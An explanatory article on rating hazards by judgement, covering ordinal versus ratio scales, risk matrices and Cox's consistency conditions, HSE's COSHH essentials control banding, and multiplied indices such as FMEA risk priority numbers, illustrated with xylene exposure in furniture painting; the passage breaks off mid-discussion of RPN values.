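# Ordinal risk tiers and quantitative risk scoring when hazards are rated by judgement

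## Hazard, exposure and risk, and three ways to rate them

Risk rating means assigning a hazard a level, a score or an estimated magnitude, so that the people responsible for it can decide how much protection against it is needed. Employers rate the chemicals and machines in their workplaces, engineers rate the ways an aircraft or a reactor can fail, and companies that develop artificial intelligence have begun to rate what their most capable models could do. The same hazard often gets different ratings under different methods, or from different people using the same method.

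When a worker in a furniture factory brushes solvent-based paint onto cabinets, the paint gives off xylene, a solvent whose vapour irritates the eyes and airways, causes headaches and dizziness, and can kill at very high concentrations. *Quantitative differences between common occupational health risk assessment models* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports xylene levels at 20 brushing positions in Chinese furniture factories. The mean was 25.2 milligrams per cubic metre of air (mg/m³), with values from 1.65 to 172.6.

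The answer depends on distinguishing hazard, exposure and risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, so xylene is a hazard even in a sealed tin with nobody near it. Exposure is how much of the hazard people come into contact with, how often and for how long. The hazard was the same at all 20 brushing positions, but the concentration differed by a factor of about a hundred. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and it can be slight at one position and serious at another even when both painters use the same product.

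Official definitions of risk differ on whether it includes severity. The European Union's *Council Directive 98/24/EC* (1998), which sets minimum rules for protecting workers from chemicals, defines hazard as an intrinsic property of a substance and risk as the likelihood that the harm will occur under the conditions of use or exposure, without mentioning severity. *Five steps to risk assessment*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines risk as the chance of harm "together with an indication of how serious the harm could be". A painter who gets a mild headache most afternoons therefore runs a high risk under the directive's definition and perhaps a moderate one under HSE's. The six workplace methods that Xu and colleagues compared all use the broader definition, since each combines harmful consequences with their probability.

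The directive also lists what an employer must consider: the hazardous properties, the level, type and duration of exposure, the amount in use, any exposure limits, the effect of protective measures and the results of health checks. If workers are exposed to several chemicals, the employer must assess them in combination. The brushing positions had at least five, including styrene and ethyl acetate. The directive prescribes no formula for combining these factors into a rating.

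### What the numbers on a scale permit

A rating may be a word, a rank or a measurement, and these do not all support the same arithmetic. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, drew up the classification that most later writers use. His test was to replace the numbers with others that represent the same facts equally well and see which conclusions still hold. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) uses length as a simple example. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion that holds in only one of them is not a conclusion about length.

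An ordinal scale gives an order and no distances. Stevens's example was the hardness of minerals, and low, medium and high is another. Any renumbering that preserves the order is as good as the original, so a median is safe, while sums, averages and products depend on the numbers someone happened to pick:

If low, medium and high are scored 1, 2 and 3, a low and a high rating add up to 4, the same as two medium ratings. If high is scored 10 instead, the low and high ratings add up to 11, while the two medium ratings still add up to 4.

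On an interval scale equal steps stand for equal differences, but the zero is a convention. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is the usual example. Differences and averages hold up under a change of scale, and ratios do not:

Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 °C are equally spaced, and they remain equally spaced when converted to 50, 68 and 86 °F. Their ratios change, however. Dividing 20 by 10 gives 2, but dividing the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 by 50, gives 1.36.

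A ratio scale has a true zero, as concentration, duration and probability do. Only the size of the unit is open to choice, so all the ordinary arithmetic works, and "twice as much" has a meaning:

In milligrams per cubic metre: 20 ÷ 10 = 2.  
In micrograms per cubic metre: 20,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2.

Writers disagree about how strictly to apply this to risk ratings. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, argues that no one would multiply the words "high risk" and "moderate impact", and that replacing the words with numbers makes the operation look sensible without making it so. Stevens was more lenient. He wrote that averages of ranks are wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal, but he allowed the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often gives fruitful results. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval,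 and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), objected to the classification itself, arguing that its users ignore both the criticisms it met from the start and decades of later work in data analysis.

Whether it is valid to add risk ranks depends largely on what the ranks represent. If each step on a severity scale means ten times as much harm as the step below, the ranks are logarithms of a quantity, and adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. But Krisper describes an engineering scale that runs from annoyance, through the loss of secondary and then primary functions, to a failure of safety, and nobody knows how far apart those steps are.

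### Three families of method

Reviewers commonly sort workplace risk assessment methods into qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative, as *Occupational health risk assessment methods in China* does. These categories roughly correspond to banded tiers, indices and quantitative models.

Banded tiers turn input categories into an output category, usually one with a required response. The best-known form is the risk matrix, a grid that combines a likelihood category and a severity category into a tier. It can give the same rating to risks of very different size. Control banding recommends protection directly, without stating the risk. In HSE's *COSHH essentials*, named after the British regulations on substances hazardous to health, the user enters the hazard statements on the product's label, the dustiness of a solid or the volatility of a liquid, and whether the job uses a small, medium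 or large amount. The scheme then recommends one of four control approaches: general ventilation, engineering control such as local exhaust, containment, or expert advice. For the painter, a label reading "harmful if inhaled" puts the solvent in the second-lowest of five hazard groups, and a boiling point of about 140 °C makes it medium in volatility at room temperature. If the painter uses it by the litre, the scheme recommends engineering control without requiring anyone to measure the air.

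The method's simplicity makes it suitable for small firms. HSE chose controls that they can achieve, and the United Nations training institute UNITAR lists the *COSHH Essentials e-tool* among its tools for small and medium-sized enterprises. Banding is also useful because few chemicals have exposure limits. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of strategies for the occupational health risk assessment of chemical toxicants*, note that a leading American set of limits covers a few hundred substances, while more than 140 million chemicals are registered.

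An index turns rating points into a number. A method from Singapore's Ministry of Manpower gives a substance a hazard rating, based on evidence that it causes cancer or on its acute toxicity, and an exposure rating, then takes the square root of their product. The exposure rating comes from the measured concentration divided by the occupational exposure limit, the highest average concentration permitted or recommended in workplace air. Without measurements, the assessor works it out from points for vapour pressure, control measures, weekly amount and weekly hours. China's 2017 guideline on workplace chemicals drew on this method, *COSHH essentials* and the American model described next. Engineers also use indices. Failure mode and effects analysis, a method for ranking the ways a product can fail, multiplies ranks, while the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, according to Krisper,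 adds them.

A quantitative model turns measurements or numerical estimates into an exposure in physical units or a probability of harm. The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the inhalation part of its *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2009) for assessors at contaminated sites, and occupational health researchers have since applied it in factories. The assessor averages the concentration over the hours, days and years of exposure, then divides the result by a reference concentration, the level that EPA considers to be without appreciable harm. The ratio is called the hazard quotient, and a value above 1 is a warning. Xu and colleagues used a reference concentration for xylene of 0.1 mg/m³ in the furniture study. For a painter who works eight hours a day on 250 days a year in the mean concentration of 25.2 mg/m³, the quotient is about 58. The method cannot be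 used where EPA has published no reference concentration. *The prediction of occupational health risks of benzene in the printing industry* adds that the result separates risks only into "high" and "low", so a calculation in physical units may end up as a two-tier scheme.

### Where judgement enters

Control banding depends on the user's judgement and, less visibly, on judgement built into its table. The user rates the dustiness of a solid, which HSE describes as a "subjective assessment", on a scale from pellets that stay whole to fine, light powders. For the table, an advisory subgroup used professional judgement to decide which combinations of dustiness or volatility and amount belong in the same exposure band, and how far each control approach would reduce exposure. HSE checked these predictions against published measurements where it had them and relied on peer review where it had none.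 One test changed an entry in the table by showing that medium amounts of a highly volatile liquid in the lowest hazard group needed engineering control, where the subgroup had thought ventilation was enough. Because every user of *COSHH essentials* uses the same table, the subgroup's judgement cannot make them disagree with each other, but it can make all of them disagree with users of another method.

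An assessor who uses an index has to award points, and the descriptions of the points are open to interpretation. ISO 26262 gives one exposure rank to driving situations that occur "a few times a year" for most drivers and the next rank to those that occur "once a month or more often" for an average driver. Krisper asks where a situation that arises six times a year should go. The choice can affect the safety class, and he estimates that a drop from the strictest class to the one below can halve the development effort, so a manufacturer has a reason to prefer the lower rank.

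The quantitative model depends on choices that are not obvious from its equations. Using the highest concentration at the brushing positions instead of the mean multiplies the painter's hazard quotient by almost seven. The working pattern of eight hours a day and 250 days a year is also an assumption, unless someone has recorded it. Setting the reference concentration requires further decisions. EPA's *Provisional Peer-Reviewed Toxicity Values for Xylenes (CASRN 1330-20-7)* (2009) lists the uncertainty factors that its toxicologists may apply to account for extrapolation from animals to humans, differences between people, studies shorter than the exposure of concern, studies that found no harmless dose, and missing data. Choosing 10 instead of 3 for one of these factors more than triples every resulting hazard quotient. The agency is open about its use of judgement, and its database entry,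 *Xylenes (CASRN 1330-20-7)* (1987), presents the summaries of health effects as a consensus that its scientists reached in review.

"Quantitative" describes the output, which is a probability or a value in physical units, and ratios between results have a meaning. The inputs can still be subjective. A tier doesn't have to rest on opinion. For example, the volatility band in *COSHH essentials* follows from a boiling point and a working temperature, which two competent users can look up and agree on.

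### Three sources of disagreement

Two ratings of the same job may differ because of the judged inputs, the reference value, or the rule that turns inputs into a result. Separating these causes requires varying one while holding the others constant.

Isolating the effect of judged inputs requires several people to apply the same method to the same case, which a comparison of methods does not do by itself. Xu and colleagues suggest that three of the six methods in the furniture study separated high-risk from low-risk industries poorly because they rely on the assessor's experience. That may be right, but the study did not test how much assessors differed, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

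Assessors who make the same judgements can still disagree widely if they use different reference values. The mean of 25.2 mg/m³ at the brushing positions is just under 6 parts per million of xylene. For vapours in the painter's hazard group, HSE counts anything from 5 to 50 parts per million as adequate control. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the typical xylene level at the painting positions was about a fifth of the occupational exposure limit, although the highest readings exceeded the limit. The painter's exposure is about 58 times EPA's reference concentration.

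These values have different purposes. An occupational limit applies to workers over a set reference period, and the European Union's binding limits must reflect what is feasible as well as what protects health. EPA's reference concentration is meant to protect the whole population, including more sensitive people, over a lifetime of continuous inhalation exposure. Another American agency publishes "minimal risk levels" for xylenes. AIHA (2026), an association of occupational hygienists, says these levels are used to screen hazardous waste sites and do not by themselves call for action.

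Different rules can give different results even when assessors agree on every input and reference value. Suppose they give a substance a hazard rating of 5 and an exposure rating of 1. The Singapore formula gives 2.2, a plain average gives 3, and a rule that takes the higher rating gives 5. The rule also includes the cut-offs between levels. To compare the EPA model with the others, Xu and colleagues put every hazard quotient of 2 or more into the highest of five levels, so a painter with a quotient of 58 gets the same rating as one with a quotient of 2.

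## Risk matrices and control bands

The designer of a risk matrix chooses the cut-offs before anyone uses it to rate a hazard. The most common grid in the oil and gas industry is five by five, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), which summarises a paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel. Some companies use three by three and others eight by eight. Each row or column can be labelled with a range of numbers, such as a probability of 1 to 5% or a loss of USD 100,000 to 250,000, or with just a word. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* requires each axis to span the full range of possible outcomes. The designer then assigns a tier to each cell.

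The American military standard MIL-STD-882C, as Krisper reproduces it, has five levels of frequency and four of severity:

| | Negligible | Marginal | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Medium | High | High | High |
| Probable | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Occasional | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Remote | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Improbable | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

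Suppose a team judges that a fuel hose will burst occasionally and that a burst will do marginal damage. The matrix rates this combination as medium, and the team applies the response assigned to that tier. In the oil industry's colours, green usually means the risk is acceptable, yellow means it should be monitored and reduced if possible, and red means it is unacceptable without mitigation. If a stronger hose makes a burst a remote event, the rating falls to low.

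*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) points out that experts sometimes have to decide for themselves where one category ends and the next begins. Better descriptors remove much of that problem. For example, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) adapts criteria from Britain's National Health Service for a study of blood transfusion. An injury is of medium severity if it lengthens a hospital stay by 4 to 15 days, and of high severity if it adds more than 15. Two nurses could probably agree on the severity of an injury after it happened, but beforehand they still have to decide which outcome to rate, since the same fall may cause a bruise or a death. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) argues that nobody can categorise the severity of an uncertain consequence objectively.

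Wall also objects to the colours. They represent how much somebody wants to avoid an outcome, so he considers them meaningless unless the decision-maker chose them.

### Control banding with *COSHH essentials*

HSE's *COSHH essentials* also works from a grid. Behind it is a calculation in air concentrations that the user doesn't have to see.

The first step is to read the label and assign the substance to one of five hazard groups, A to E. For each of the first four, HSE sets a range of concentrations that counts as adequate control. For vapours, the ranges are 50 to 500 parts per million (ppm) in group A, 5 to 50 in group B, 0.5 to 5 in group C and below 0.5 in group D. Group E has no range because it contains substances that can damage genes or sensitise the airways, for which HSE thinks the evidence is too weak to identify a level without significant risk.

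Small, medium and large amounts mean grams, kilograms and tonnes of a solid, or millilitres, litres and cubic metres of a liquid. The amount and the dustiness or volatility together place the job in one of four exposure bands, each about ten times higher than the one before. The scheme predicts a concentration for each type of control, assuming that engineering control leaves a tenth of the exposure that general ventilation does, and containment a hundredth. The user should adopt the simplest control whose predicted concentration is within or below the target range.

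For the furniture painter, who uses litres of a medium-volatility solvent in group B, the calculation is:

Target range: 5 to 50 ppm  
Predicted with general ventilation: 50 to 500 ppm  
Predicted with engineering control: 5 to 50 ppm

The scheme therefore recommends engineering control. In the same group, a job that uses kilograms of a moderately dusty solid needs engineering control, and one that uses tonnes needs containment.

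The full set of answers for solids is below, where 1 is general ventilation, 2 is engineering control, 3 is containment and 4 is expert advice:

| Hazard group | Lowest exposure band | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In groups A to D, cells on the same rising diagonal have the same control because both axes go up in factors of ten. A substance one group more hazardous therefore needs the same control if the job involves a tenth of the exposure. As a precaution, HSE made two of the published entries for liquids stricter than the calculation required.

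The online version also relaxes containment to engineering control, or engineering control to general ventilation, if the task takes less than 15 minutes a day. HSE reasons that 30 minutes at ten times an eight-hour limit gives the same exposure as 300 minutes at the limit, which is less than a full shift.

A firm can follow the scheme's advice without measuring anything. When HSE launched the scheme, it was confident that this advice would lead to adequate control "in the vast majority of situations".

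*Evaluation of COSHH Essentials for Vapor Degreasing and Bag Filling Operations* (Jones and Nicas, 2005) checked the scheme against air measurements from NIOSH, the American occupational health institute. The measurements came from reports on 34 facilities that cleaned metal parts in solvent vapour and 22 that filled bags with powders. Where some control was in place, the concentration still exceeded the scheme's target range in 139 of 179 degreasing measurements (78%) and 76 of 159 bag-filling measurements (48%). There were also errors in the other direction. Where the scheme called for a control and the site had none, the concentration was within or below the target range in 102 of 167 degreasing measurements and 3 of 26 bag-filling measurements.

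Much of the 78% failure rate may come from the reference value. The scheme's target for perchloroethylene, a common degreasing solvent, was below 0.5 ppm, while the American legal limit was 100 ppm. Only 6% of all the degreasing samples exceeded the legal limits. Jones and Nicas also had to count a control as present even if it was not the recommended one or did not work properly. For perchloroethylene, the scheme's recommendation is to seek expert advice. The investigators had not picked their sampling days at random.

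An earlier comparison with German measurements, by Tischer and colleagues (2003), was more favourable. As Jones and Nicas describe it, most concentrations were within or below the target ranges. The exceptions included small quantities of volatile liquids under general ventilation, where 5 to 22% of samples were above the target range. Neither comparison followed firms that had used the scheme, and Jones and Nicas proposed such a study as the next step.

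### Cox's three conditions

Cox asked when the tiers of a matrix can agree with a numerical ranking, taking risk to be frequency multiplied by severity. He proposed three conditions, which are explained in detail in the Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*. Weak consistency requires every risk in the top tier to be larger than every risk in the bottom tier. Betweenness requires a hazard to pass through a middle tier if its frequency and severity rise together and take it from the bottom tier to the top. Consistent colouring requires cells that cover similarly extreme risks to have the same colour. A cell is red if it contains risks as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in a green cell. The rule for green is the same with red and green, and high and low, swapped.

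Equal risks lie on a curve, but the cells of a risk matrix have straight edges. With both scales running from 0 to 1, a frequency of 0.8 and a severity of 0.1 give the same risk as 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.1 and 0.8. The curve through these points falls from left to right and cuts across cells. If a red cell shares an edge with a green one, a curve crossing that edge passes through both cells. Points just above the curve in the green cell then have higher risk than points just below it in the red cell. This breaks weak consistency, which requires every risk in a red cell to be higher than every risk in a green one. No cell in the bottom row or left column can be red either, because those cells include frequencies or severities near zero, and therefore risks near zero.

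Together, the conditions allow only one way to colour a three-by-three or four-by-four grid with three colours. The left column and bottom row must be green. The top right cell is red in the smaller grid, the four cells in the top right corner are red in the larger one, and the remaining cells in both are yellow.

The military matrix above fails this test in four cells. "Frequent and negligible" and "improbable and catastrophic" should be low instead of medium, and "frequent and marginal" and "remote and catastrophic" should not be high. Whether these are faults depends on two assumptions. The first is that "improbable" extends down to zero. If it had a lower limit above zero, a catastrophe in that row could still be a large risk, and the argument about the bottom row would fail. The second is Cox's definition of risk, which gives a 1% chance of losing a hundred lives the same weight as the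 certain loss of one. Someone who considers the 1% chance worse has a reason, of the kind Wall describes, to keep the catastrophe out of the low tier.

Levine, whose work Vatanpour and colleagues discuss, proposes logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the frequency or severity by a fixed amount. Equal risks then lie on straight diagonals, as they do in HSE's table for solids. Tiers still overlap, because if every step is tenfold, the risks in one cell span a factor of a hundred, and the top of that range overlaps the bottom of the next diagonal's range. But a hazard can't pose a greater risk than one two diagonals above it, so ranking errors can occur only between neighbouring diagonals.

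### Range compression and rank reversal

A matrix with few tiers must give the same rating to risks that differ greatly. In an example from JPT, the top severity category starts at a loss of USD 20 million, so a loss of that size gets the same score as one of USD 50 billion, about what BP lost in the Macondo blowout. Control bands also group together widely differing values. The 20 xylene readings from the furniture factories run from about 0.4 to 40 ppm, and all lie within or below the target range for group B.

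Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A two-by-two grid shows why the fraction is so small. Suppose the cell with low frequency and low severity is rated low, the opposite corner high, and the other two medium. If hazards fall evenly across the grid, one pair in eight has one hazard in the low cell and the other in the high cell, and these are the only pairs that the tiers are certain to put in the right order. The tiers can't order two hazards that are rated the same, and they may wrongly order a medium hazard against a low or high one.

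In *Yet another article about risk matrices*, which also promotes risk-assessment software, Talbot (2023) defends matrices from his experience as a security consultant. He says that lists of several hundred risks can usually be reduced to 30 to 50, and that treating the ten most serious generally deals with the next 20 as well. A shorter list makes a matrix more manageable but doesn't change the share of pairs that the tiers can order. Merging risks is also difficult because, according to the international standard on risk assessment quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, users cannot add up ratings, so a matrix has no rule for how many low risks make a medium one.

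Assessors also tend to use the middle of the scale. Talbot cites Douglas Hubbard's finding that 75% of the scores in a set of information-technology projects were 3 or 4. Critics treat this as a bias that further narrows the range of scores. Talbot thinks the scores may be accurate, because organisations have already dealt with frequent catastrophes and don't record minor harms such as paper cuts. Both explanations are plausible, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

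Rank reversal is more serious, because it can lead people to spend money on the wrong hazard. Krisper repeats an example that Cox based on the military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent. The smaller spill has negligible severity and is rated medium, while the larger has at least marginal severity and is rated high. Yet the leak rated medium loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, compared with ten pounds for the leak rated high.

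The assessor applied the matrix correctly. Severity is rated per event, and the top frequency category has no upper limit, so a leak that happens 840 times a week gets no more weight than one that just reaches that category. The resulting order is wrong only if the total amount of fuel matters. If the soil can absorb an ounce at a time but ten pounds at once would reach a stream, the order may be right.

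### When frequent hazards are mild and severe ones rare

Cox's harshest finding concerns hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. He used the grid of two by two, and Vatanpour and colleagues give the relationship in a general form, frequency = z − severity. Take z as 0.75 and cut both axes at 0.5:

Severity 0.375, frequency 0.375: risk 0.141, rating low  
Severity 0.1, frequency 0.65: risk 0.065, rating medium

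The first hazard has more than twice the risk but the lower rating. On this line, a hazard is rated low only if its severity is between 0.25 and 0.5, where the risk is always above 0.125. Every hazard rated medium has a risk of 0.125 or less. The matrix therefore puts every pair of a low and a medium hazard in the wrong order. Cox calls this "worse than useless" because tossing a coin would get half of the pairs right.

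The result depends heavily on the correlation between frequency and severity, and also on where the hazards lie relative to the cut-offs. If frequency and severity are independent and evenly distributed, a random hazard from the medium tier has a larger risk than a random hazard from the low tier about 83% of the time. If frequency equals severity, the matrix makes no ordering errors between tiers. Even a perfect negative correlation doesn't always cause errors. If z is 1.25 instead of 0.75, every hazard rated high has a risk of at least 0.375, and every hazard rated medium has a lower risk.

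Talbot fairly objects that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two grid. Talbot also objects that rare disasters and common mishaps are hard to assess with any method, but multiplying the estimates directly would avoid this particular error, even though it wouldn't correct bad estimates.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlations between frequency and severity to be common, because risk management has made many severe events rare. They tested a risk matrix on 12 infections transmissible by blood transfusion, using Canadian frequency data from 1987 to 1996 and their own severity ratings. The rank correlation was −0.81, close to the situation Cox warned about. The matrix showed clear range compression, with calculated risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference, in the low tier. But every infection it rated medium had a larger calculated risk than every infection it rated low.

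The researchers produced a reversal only by adding four hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these got medium ratings with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus in the low tier had a risk of 10 on the same curve. This is fairly weak evidence that the problem occurs in practice. The calculated risks also depended on judgement, since the researchers had converted their severity ratings into round numbers from 10 to 100,000. They concluded that organisations should keep using the matrix to start a discussion about what can go wrong, but not to make the decision.

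### Matrices in the oil industry

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched a petroleum engineering database and found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices. They removed 120 published before 2000, kept the 68 that both promoted matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, and dropped repeated examples, which left 30. Most of the papers they examined coloured the cells inconsistently, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones.

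Five of the 30 papers gave lower scores to worse outcomes, and the other 25 gave higher ones. The researchers found that this choice, which should be arbitrary, can change which hazard ranks first once users combine the scores. They then widened and narrowed the categories without changing the hazards. With most of the scoring arrangements, JPT reports, a small change in the ranges could lead to a large change in priorities. Because nobody's judgement of the hazards had changed, a difference of this kind between two companies' rankings would not show that their assessors judged the hazards differently.

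Talbot objects that the study rated items such as "well-control issues", which combine so many causes and consequences that no tool could rate them well. More precise risk statements would help the assessors, but the instability would remain because it comes from the scores and ranges.

He has a stronger reply to Cox's claim that a matrix can't support an efficient allocation of resources. Under the international risk management standard ISO 31000, he says, organisations decide on treatment at a later evaluation stage, using other information as well. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues need treatment first and which need no further attention for now. That is a much more modest use than the one JPT describes, in which most companies' policy is to mitigate everything in the red area.

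Thomas and his co-authors found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions. Talbot found no evidence linking their use to how long organisations survive, and little research on their benefits. The debate over matrices has so far relied mostly on mathematics and experience, with hardly any data on outcomes.

### How people read the grid

There is better evidence on whether people understand a matrix that someone else has filled in. The UK government publishes one in its National Risk Register, which covers the accidents, natural hazards and attacks that the country may face. The matrix has five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and above 25%. Each band is about five times as likely as the one before, but the 2017 edition labelled its axes 1 to 5, as if the steps were equal. A reader who takes the labels literally will underestimate how much more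 is gained by moving a risk from level 4 to 3 than from level 2 to 1.

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) describe two online experiments with members of the British public, using hypothetical floods and the register's likelihood bands. In the first, they randomly assigned 1,426 people to a standard grid, a grid with square cells, a redesigned grid whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. Participants then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two flood defences had reduced a likelihood more.

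The average scores were 7.60 for the standard grid, 7.20 for the square cells, 7.75 for the unequal cells and 7.21 for the text. Only the unequal cells produced a significantly higher average than the text, by about half a question.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels and the position of the key. Some people saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the previous one. The mean scores out of 18 were:

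| Labels and key | Standard grid | Unequal cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5, key built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625, separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625, key built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels made by far the largest difference, raising the average score from 7.61 to 10.39. Some improvement is unsurprising because people could read "how many times more likely" off the axis, but the improvement remained when the researchers excluded those questions. They found no significant difference between the unequal cells and the standard grid in either experiment. With the new labels and a separate key, scores were slightly higher for a paragraph of text than for either grid.

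In their poster about this work, *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu report scores of 7 out of 18 for the usual matrix and 11 out of 18 for their redesigned one, and say that the 2020 National Risk Register adopted the redesigned matrix's shape. The redesigned matrix had both the unequal cells and the new labels, but the standard grid scored 10.86 with the same labels and a built-in key, so the shape accounts for little of the improvement.

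The register's impact scale is only ordinal, so the new labels, such as the 625 printed beside its top level, may suggest a precision that the assessors never had. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge this but consider vague words the greater danger. Their participants saw only one or two risks at a time, and most had never used a matrix. Those who had used one did comparatively well with the standard grid, so risk managers might gain less from the change.

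In another set of studies that the poster describes, people preferred actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and the most numerate participants were the most likely to show this bias. Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out of a matrix when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

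## Indices that multiply or add ratings

A risk index uses the same kind of ratings as a risk matrix, but the user multiplies or adds them to get a number instead of a colour. Two hazards in the same tier can then have different scores. Whether the scores rank hazards meaningfully depends on what one point on each scale represents.

### Three common formulas

The best-known index is the risk priority number (RPN), which engineers use in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways a product or manufacturing process could fail, such as a headlight switch that sticks in the cold, and rates each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales:

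RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

A severity of 1 means that customers would barely notice the failure, and 10 means that it could endanger someone without warning. Occurrence is how often the cause arises. The detection scale runs opposite to what its name suggests, with 1 meaning that the manufacturer is almost certain to catch the problem and 10 that it has little or no chance. The team works down the list from the highest RPN. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the method to a 1949 American military standard. Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s.

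The Fine–Kinney method, which William Fine and G. F. Kinney developed at US Navy laboratories in the 1970s, applies a similar formula to workplace accidents:

Risk score = probability × exposure × consequence

In the usual version, probability runs from 0.1 (virtually impossible) to 10 (to be expected), exposure from 0.5 (about once a year) to 10 (continuous), and consequence from 1 (a minor injury) to 100 (a catastrophe with many deaths). The steps are uneven, with daily exposure rated 6 and weekly exposure 3. A single death is rated 15. If a worker climbs a ladder every day and a fatal fall is only remotely possible (a probability rating of 1), the score is 1 × 6 × 15 = 90, which is high enough to call for correction.

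Singapore's formula for chemicals is √(hazard rating × exposure rating). Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The prediction of occupational health risks of n-Hexane*, describe how to work out the exposure rating with and without air measurements. The measured concentration that the assessor compares with the occupational exposure limit is a weekly average. For a printer who cleans rollers ten times a week, for half an hour each time, in air containing 80 mg/m³ of solvent, the average over a 40-hour week is:

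10 × 0.5 × 80 ÷ 40 = 10 mg/m³

Without measurements, the assessor gives each of four exposure factors 1 to 5 points and takes the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. With 5 points for vapour pressure, 4 for control measures, 2 for weekly amount and 5 for weekly hours, and a hazard rating of 4:

Exposure rating = fourth root of (5 × 4 × 2 × 5) = 3.8  
Risk = √(4 × 3.8) = 3.9, which rounds to 4, or "high"

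The square root brings the result back to a scale of 1 to 5 without changing the order of the products, but the rounding does matter. If both ratings are whole numbers, only 5 and 5 produce a "very high" result, because 5 and 4 give 4.47, which rounds down to 4.

### Relabelling the categories

Suppose a team rates severity and occurrence in five ordered categories. A leaking seal is in the fourth category for severity and the second for occurrence, and a sticking door is in the third category for both. On an ordinal scale, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 is as legitimate a numbering as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5:

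| Category numbers | Leaking seal | Sticking door | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | Door |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 3 × 3 = 9 | Seal |

The ranking has changed although nobody has changed their judgement of the seal or the door. The order stays the same under every numbering only when one hazard is rated at least as high as the other on every scale and higher on at least one. In that case, the team can see the order from the ratings without multiplying them.

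Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, calls the RPN "nonsense squared" for this reason. He accepts ordering failures by judgement but objects to multiplying the ratings, which would still be a problem if two teams agreed on every rating. Using fewer levels doesn't help either. One of his clients replaced the ten-point scales with four levels, numbered 1, 3, 6 and 9, but was still multiplying ranks.

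### When to add and when to multiply

Adding is right when the ratings are logarithms. Suppose each point means ten times more, and take one risk with ratings of 8 and 2, and another with ratings of 5 and 4:

| Ratings | Actual risk | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 10⁸ × 10² = 10¹⁰ | 10 | 16 |
| 5 and 4 | 10⁵ × 10⁴ = 10⁹ | 9 | 20 |

The first risk is ten times larger than the second. The sums correctly differ by one point, since each point on this scale represents a tenfold difference, but the products rank the smaller risk higher.

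Adding ratings is only correct if one point means the same factor on every scale. If a severity point means ten times the harm but an occurrence point means twice the frequency, an occurrence point should count for about 0.3 of a severity point. A plain sum counts the two equally, which gives occurrence more than three times its proper weight.

The car safety standard ISO 26262 adds ranks from three scales, which Krisper describes as logarithmic: severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means the driver is least able to avoid the harm). A total of 10 puts the hazard in class D, the strictest. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 put it in classes C, B and A, and lower totals require only normal quality management. The standard presents these rules as a set of matrices, which give the same classes as the sum.

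Multiplying is right when the points are proportional to the quantities they represent, so that a 6 is twice a 3. For example, multiplying probability by loss correctly gives a 2% chance of losing $50,000 the same expected loss as a 1% chance of losing $100,000. Ordinary scores rarely meet this condition, according to eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, which summarises criticisms by the consultant Douglas Hubbard. The uneven points of Fine–Kinney are an improvement on a 1-to-10 scale, but they aren't proportional either. Daily exposure gets 12 times as many points as yearly exposure, although a full-time worker exposed every working day is exposed about 250 times a year.

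### Gaps, ties and hidden weights

The RPN looks like a scale with a thousand steps. Wheeler points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different values. Sorting the products by how many of the three ratings are 7 confirms his count:

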